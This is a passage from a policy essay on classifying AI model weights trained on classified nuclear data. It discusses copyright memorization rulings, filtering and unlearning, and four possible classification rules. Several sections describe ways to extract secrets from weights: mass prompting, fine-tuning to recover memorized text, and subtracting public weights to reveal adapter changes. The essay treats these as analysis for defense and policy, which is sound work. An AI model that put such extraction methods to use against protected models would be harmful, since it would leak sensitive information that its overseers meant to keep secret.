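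According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the Munich court considered it irrelevant that the song lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, because the model could still produce them in recognizable form. The probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%", according to the judgment as quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. In the translation by Taylor Wessing (2025), the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", and the court didn't need to decide how memorization works in detail.

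On November 4, the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency that had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim, which was about the training itself, so the court had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that the law could apply to something intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But the court found that the model was not a copy, because its weights had never stored the images, although the images had altered them during training (Simkins, *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*).

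The Munich and London courts could both be right about the facts before them, because memorization varies so much between works. The Munich court had lyrics that the model reproduced almost word for word, while the London court decided on the basis that Stable Diffusion held no copies.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (MME, 2026). Getty received permission to appeal the same month. A High Court judge said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the United States, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) did not analyse whether weights are copies,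 according to Taylor Wessing.

The Munich court's approach is useful for secrecy because it asks what people can get out of the weights, not what the numbers look like. But copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and generally not the facts. Classification protects the facts, in any wording. The two can give opposite answers:

| What the model does | Copyright | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
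| Recites a chapter of a recent novel | Possible infringement | No concern |
| Gives a weapon's secret dimension in its own words | Generally no infringement | Classified |
| Calculates the pressures in a classified table without storing the table | Probably no infringement | Classified |
| Works out a weapon design from public facts | Generally no infringement | Possibly classified |

Copyright law also permits some copying, such as fair use in the United States. Damages can compensate an author after unlawful copying, but they can't make a leaked weapon design secret again.

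The laws might also treat rare outputs differently. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the practical risk to an author may be limited if it takes thousands of prompts to reproduce a work once. A foreign weapons laboratory with its own copy of the weights could easily run millions of prompts, but it would still have to recognize the right answer. If a model gives the correct three-digit door code once in 1,000 tries and every other code equally often, its answers reveal nothing about which code is correct. If the correct code appears 30 times and each of the others about once, it stands out even though the model is wrong 97 percent of the time.

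### Filtering and unlearning

The simplest precaution is to remove risky material before training. Borkar and colleagues built a program that predicts which sequences a model will memorize, removed the top 10 percent of its list, and fine-tuned a model on the rest. The percentages below are the shares of sequences memorized.

| Fine-tuning data | All data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
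|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 1.87 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 2.90 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| General web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |

The model lost almost no general ability. But the test counted only word-for-word recitation, and the *Hubble* result on paraphrases suggests that a fact could remain in sequences the filter didn't flag. Half of the memorized code also remained. That may be acceptable to a company worried about embarrassing outputs, but not to someone guarding weapon designs.

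Another method, differentially private training, limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted items from models trained this way in 9,600 attempts, some of them on items repeated 50 times. But the method also reduced the models' accuracy considerably. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33 percent, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent and Gemma 2's from 87 to 74 percent.

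The formal guarantee is weaker than the zero suggests. At the setting they used, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to *e*⁵, or about 148, with a small allowance for exceptions. For 50 copies of the same fact, the limit becomes *e*²⁵⁰, which is no protection. The good result is therefore an observation about these models and tests, and a more determined attack might do better. A more basic problem is that the method aims to hide what is peculiar to one record while keeping what many records have in common, so it is not designed to hide a secret that runs through a laboratory's whole archive.

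Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model after training, which is difficult because a memorized passage doesn't have its own place in the weights. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on how models change during training, describes experiments in which researchers transferred internal values between models to see what made them recite memorized text. In more than half of the cases that produced memorized tokens, the parts responsible were ones the model used for language in general. Attempts to delete a passage therefore often make the whole model worse.

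Continued training on other material is a cruder approach. Barmina and colleagues found that it only modestly reduced verbatim recitation of long passages from the original corpus. The *Hubble* models that did forget texts from the first quarter of their training were small and still had three quarters of their training to go. A finished model may need far more new text than a developer would be willing to pay for.

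According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model. Bird & Bird suggests output filters as one way to comply. A filter doesn't remove anything from the weights, so it offers no protection once someone has copied them.

Neither filtering nor unlearning works for a network that replaces a classified table, because the solver needs the network to output the table's pressures. For a language model, the reliable remedy is to return to a version of the weights from before the model was trained on the classified material. This is expensive if the material was in the original training corpus, but easy if the developers kept the public model unchanged and trained a separate adapter on the classified text, because they can then delete the adapter.

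## Possible rules for classifying model weights

The US government has announced several agreements to run commercial AI models on classified networks. It has said much less about training models there, which, unlike running them, changes their weights. No agency appears to have published a rule for classifying the weights of a model trained on classified information. The four possible rules considered here are therefore drawn from existing law and practice, and none is official policy.

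### Models on classified networks

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 began running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all the nuclear weapons laboratories share. The Pentagon has since made similar arrangements. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the department announced deals with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and other companies on May 1.

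The weapons laboratories are also getting more places to run AI. On June 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that oversees the laboratories, announced the first cloud computing system authorized across its sites to process Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). The system, set up with Amazon Web Services, will support the agency's share of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, but the announcement doesn't mention training models on it.

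The Pentagon's plans to train AI models on classified data became public in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the trained copies would be separate versions for military use. The Pentagon's ownership of the data doesn't determine how to classify the weights or whether the company could reuse them in another product.

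The weapons laboratories may already have trained models on Secret reports. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three laboratories have moved their shared training system onto classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own data. The paper calls the data "proprietary", which doesn't prove that it included Secret reports, but training on such reports is a likely reason to use a classified machine. The project's purpose also suggests this, since Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes models for "ND applications", which presumably means nuclear deterrence.

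Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that the weights the three sites exchange can leak information about the data used to train them, and describe release reviews to manage the risk. Before sharing a model, its performance figures or its outputs, staff are supposed to name the likely attacks, justify the protections they chose and ask whether the release is safe. This review is the closest thing to a public procedure for weights at these laboratories, but it doesn't assign a classification level.

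Averaging the weights gives less protection than one might expect. In the earlier example, where the laboratories' values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 averaged 0.4, the first two laboratories could pool what they know and calculate

3 × 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7

which is the third laboratory's number. A rule for weights therefore has to cover the files exchanged during training as well as the finished model.

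### What staff would do without a rule

The nuclear classification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations don't mention AI models. The DOE's classification guides might, but the public can't read most of them. If the guides don't cover AI models either, the ordinary procedure for unreviewed material applies.

Under that procedure, staff treat a file that may contain Restricted Data as a working paper and protect it at the highest level it might contain. A derivative classifier has to review it before it leaves the group that produced it, before anyone files it permanently, or 180 days after its last change. A model retrained every month might never reach the 180-day limit. The regulation's definition of a group includes working groups, so the three laboratories could count as one group and exchange weights without a review.

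When a classifier can't find applicable guidance, the Director of the DOE's Office of Classification has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers the subject. If it doesn't, the Director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the file. This timetable is reasonable for a report, but training can produce many sets of weights. In a trial that Carlson describes, training took eight rounds, so three laboratories would return 24 sets, and no classifier could read any of them.

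### Three models to test the rules

Any proposed rule should give sensible results for at least these three models:

- The table network is a small neural network fitted to a classified table of material properties.
- The report model is a public language model that a laboratory has fine-tuned on 10,000 classified reports, 9,990 of them Confidential and ten Secret.
- The public-text model has learned only from public text, but it can combine public facts into a statement that a guide lists as classified.

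The third case is a model that was never trained on classified information but can reconstruct it from scattered facts, each harmless on its own.

### The highest level in the training data

The simplest rule is to give weights the highest classification of anything in their training data. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Training moves information from the data into the weights.
2. Nobody can inspect the weights and establish which information stayed out.
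3. When staff can't tell what a file contains, they should protect it at the highest level it might contain.

The first premise is true of any useful model, and the third is already the practice for working papers. The second is too broad. A laboratory could fit a model whose only weight is the average number of pages in its Secret reports. That weight would be Secret under this rule, even though it clearly reveals nothing about weapons.

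The main objection is that the rule would classify too much. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids officials to "unduly restrict dissemination by assigning an improper classification level", and the rule could restrict the report model in this way. Under the Department of Energy order of August 2026, people with an L clearance, which is lower than a Q clearance, can see Confidential Restricted Data but not Secret Restricted Data. An engineer with an L clearance could be allowed to read 9,990 of the 10,000 reports but not to use the model, because of the other ten.

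A defender of the rule could reply that it is only a precaution until someone has tested the model. The precaution causes little inconvenience if everyone who needs the model already has a Q clearance and works on the secure network. The laboratory could also train a second model without the ten Secret reports.

This reply works for one model over a few months, but it gets worse with time. If staff use the report model's answers to train another model, the new one is Secret too, and so is any model trained on its answers. Since Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, staff might have to guard a model several generations later because of ten forgotten reports.

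The rule can also classify too little. If the laboratory removed the ten Secret reports, the model would be Confidential, even if it could combine two Confidential facts into a Secret statement. The public-text model would always be unclassified, even if it could derive classified information.

### What the weights reveal

A second rule would classify weights only if people can get classified information out of them. It is based on the regulation's definition of classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. The argument is that a file doesn't reveal a secret if nobody can get one out of it, so the file's origin is irrelevant.

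The rule is somewhat narrower than the regulation because it leaves out the word "contains", so it would not cover a fact that a model holds but nobody has yet worked out how to extract. The rule still handles simple cases well. The table network is classified because anyone with the file can run it and copy the table, but the average page count is not classified.

It also treats a model that has learned without memorizing the same as any other model. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers want the laboratories' shared model to "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That would help with copyright but not with secrecy, because a classified fact is still classified when it is reworded.

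The difficulty is proving that a model reveals nothing. Suppose a secret comes out with probability *p* on each prompt. The chance that testers see nothing in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

After 10,000 prompts without a leak, the testers can be fairly confident that *p* is below 0.03 percent. At that rate, someone who sent a million prompts would get the secret about 300 times. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's prompts resemble the testers', but a determined attacker would try different ones. The attacker might also fine-tune the model first, since experiments have shown that this can bring back text that a model doesn't normally produce.

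The tests would also be awkward to run. The testers would need clearances because they have to know the right answers, and their list of questions and answers would be one of the most sensitive files in the laboratory. They would also have to avoid giving away the answers in their prompts. Asking whether two facts are connected, for example, already supplies most of the association. A fairer test would use only questions that someone without the secret might think of.

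If a company's public model failed, the government might not be able to say so, because of its rule against confirming secrets that have become public.

One reply is that officials always judge documents with imperfect knowledge and can correct their mistakes. The DOE reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and it could retest models on a similar schedule. Retesting would work for models on government networks, but not for weights a laboratory had already published, because people would keep their copies.

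Suppose a laboratory trains 100 models on Secret documents, and a skilled attacker could get classified information out of 20 of them. If the laboratory classifies all 100, it withholds 80 harmless models. Suppose it instead releases every model that passes a test, and the test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models and passes all the harmless ones. It then releases 80 harmless models and two dangerous ones. The laboratory can retest a wrongly classified model the next year, but it can't take back the two dangerous models it released.

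### The weights as a compilation

The report model might contain a great deal of information about weapons even if tests extract no particular secret from it. Classification by compilation is meant for collections like that. The argument for applying it to weights is that much of a model's value comes from the number and choice of its training documents, and that the weights keep this value even if they lose the documents' wording. An official should therefore judge the model as a whole.

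This would avoid an impossible amount of checking. Ten thousand reports can be paired in

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

ways, and no classifier could examine each pair for a secret association. The rule would also cover a model trained on a large set of unclassified laboratory reports that experts had chosen for their bearing on weapons. The first rule would leave that model unclassified, and a test might not find any single fact to object to.

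But any language model is useful because of its breadth. If helping a weapon designer were enough to make a compilation classified, a good physics library might count as one. The weights also lose most of the selection and arrangement that the rule is supposed to protect, since nobody can list the training documents by inspecting the weights.

An official could address the first point by requiring evidence that someone chose the documents for their relevance to weapons. That requirement would exclude an ordinary copy of the web, and probably the public-text model too. The second point is harder to answer, and it suggests that the DOE should classify the list of documents as a compilation and judge the weights by what people can do with them.

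Decisions would also be slow, because the Director would have to decide each case until a guide had a topic for it. A laboratory that retrains its model every month would have three newer versions by the end of the 90 days. The Director would do better to rule on a type of model, such as any model fine-tuned on more than a certain number of weapon reports. The DOE could then put that ruling in a guide for classifiers to apply themselves.

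The marking rules would have mixed effects. Without portion markings, a laboratory couldn't mark some layers of a model as releasable. But the ban on using a compilation as a source for classifying other documents would help, because it would stop staff from marking every answer, even a shortened cafeteria menu, as Secret just because of the model that produced it.

The rule adds very little for the table network, whose contents are already classified. The only remaining question would be whether the network as a whole should be classified at a higher level than its individual entries.

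### Adapters and retrieval stores

A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by keeping classified information out of the main weights. It could leave a public model unchanged and either train a separate adapter on the classified documents or keep them in a retrieval store.

One common kind of adapter works as follows. A language model contains many large grids of weights, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Call one of these grids *W*. The adapter adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner grids:

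*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. *B* might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the number in *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, so if staff delete the adapter, the model uses exactly the original *W* again. A checksum can confirm that the main file never changed.

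Under this rule, the laboratory can classify the adapter and leave the public model unclassified. The reasoning is that the public model contains nothing from the classified reports, because it existed before anyone trained on them, and that the adapter contains everything learned from the reports.

The Code of Federal Regulations offers some support, since it recommends putting Restricted Data in a classified addendum when that would make more information public or simplify handling. An adapter is fairly similar to such an addendum, except that it does nothing without its model, while a reader can understand an addendum by itself.

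#### The Keystone Principle

An adapter would not break the Keystone Principle, which bans splitting classified information into parts that are all unclassified, as long as the adapter stays classified. The public model is unclassified, but it was never part of the classified information.

The laboratory would break the principle if it declared the adapter unclassified because the adapter produces nothing by itself. Anyone can download the public model and combine it with the adapter. Storing *B* and *A* in separate files and calling both unclassified would be the same mistake. If the secret correction to one weight is 0.3, one file might contain 0.5 and the other 0.6, and neither file alone shows the product.

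Merging causes a similar problem. Engineers often add *BA* to *W* permanently because the combined model runs a little faster. If a weight is 0.50 in the public model and 0.53 in the combined one, anyone with both files can subtract to get the correction, 0.03. Repeating this for every weight recovers the product *BA*, apart from rounding errors. The combined file therefore needs the same classification as the adapter, even though more than 99 percent of the numbers that went into it are public.

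The same subtraction works for the weapons laboratories' shared model. According to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories trained all of Llama's weights instead of adding an adapter. Subtracting the public Llama weights from the shared model's weights would give a file containing all the changes, but the file would be as large as the model.

#### What adapters cost

A small adapter can memorize only a limited amount of text, which is good for secrecy, but it may also learn too little about the laboratory's work. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, an adapter with 40 million weights could hold 144 million bits. Sandia's first set of training text could take up to 2.6 billion bits, about 18 times as much.

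The laboratory could use a larger adapter or several separate ones. Separate adapters would solve the problem of the ten Secret reports, since an engineer with an L clearance could load one trained only on the Confidential reports. A retrieval store can be even more selective, because the software can check each document's marking before displaying it. The Department of Energy order requires networks to limit people to the specific weapon data they need, and there is no obvious way to do that with a single set of weights trained on everything.

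But facts from different adapters may form a classified association when someone loads the adapters together. With five adapters, there are 26 combinations of two or more, and the laboratory would have to decide which to allow.

The rule also doesn't determine the adapter's classification level, so the laboratory still needs one of the other rules, most likely the one that uses the highest level in the adapter's training data. It doesn't help much with the table network either, because that network isn't built on a public model. The laboratory could fit one network to the published part of the table and a second, classified network to the rest, but that only makes sense if the published part is useful by itself.

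The four rules treat the three models quite differently:

| Rule | Table network | Report model | Public-text model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level in the training data | Classified | Secret | Unclassified | Locks up harmless models and misses new associations |
| What the weights reveal | Classified | Depends on testing | Classified if it produces the association | Releases models whose secrets the tests missed |
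| Compilation | Classified for its contents anyway | The Director or a guide decides | Probably unclassified | Slow and hard to predict |
| Separate adapter or store | All of it classified | Public part unclassified, adapter classified | Unclassified | May weaken the model and ignores what the public part can work out |

Only the second rule reliably applies to the public-text model, and there the legal basis is least certain.

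### Private developers and "all data"

The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The data don't have to be produced by the government or taken from a classified file. If a private company's model combines public facts into a weapon secret, the result fits the wording of the definition as well as a laboratory report does.

Parts of the regulation are just as broad. They apply to any person, defined to include corporations, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain such data must have the DOE review it first. Read literally, this would require a company to submit the public-text model's weights for review before releasing them, if it had some reason to suspect they contained Restricted Data.

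Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, however, suggests that private work is unclassified until a senior official decides otherwise. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and the DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, although the notice doesn't have to describe the information. But new information that fits the definition is also presumed classified until the DOE rules on it, and the regulation doesn't explain how both provisions apply to a company that hasn't heard from the DOE.

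The deeper dispute is whether the government may apply the category to private work at all. Supporters of applying it cite the words "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act and the fact that a working weapon design is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted this view enough to block the article temporarily, and rejected the magazine's argument that the Act was too vague.

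Critics reply that the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, especially when the writer has used only public sources. It is also unfair to expect people to recognize that their own conclusions match a secret list. No appeals court ruled on the *Progressive* decision, so it is weak support for a general power to block publication. The same objections would apply to Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that published weights might be "born secret".

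AI strengthens the critics' point about fairness. Howard Morland knew what his article said, but a company that trains a model on the web may not know that the model can produce a particular association until a user asks the right question. The company also can't check the model's output against classification guides it isn't allowed to read. It is also unclear whether the company or the user would have generated the information.

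The government's case is stronger if someone with a clearance has warned the company, or if the company has trained the model specifically for weapon design. A written decision by the Secretary would then give the company an order to obey or challenge in court. But the company, and anyone else who read the notice closely, would also learn from it that there was something worth finding in the weights.

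The DOE considers how widely known a fact already is before classifying it, so it would have to consider how many other models could produce the same association. The secret may still be worth protecting if only one experimental model can produce the association, and only after thousands of attempts, but restricting one company's weights would achieve very little if half a dozen public models can produce it on request.

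In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which the whole nuclear classification regulation would expire in July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. The rule was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless the department withdrew it after significant objections. The definition of Restricted Data would remain in force even if the regulation expired, because Congress put it in the Atomic Energy Act.
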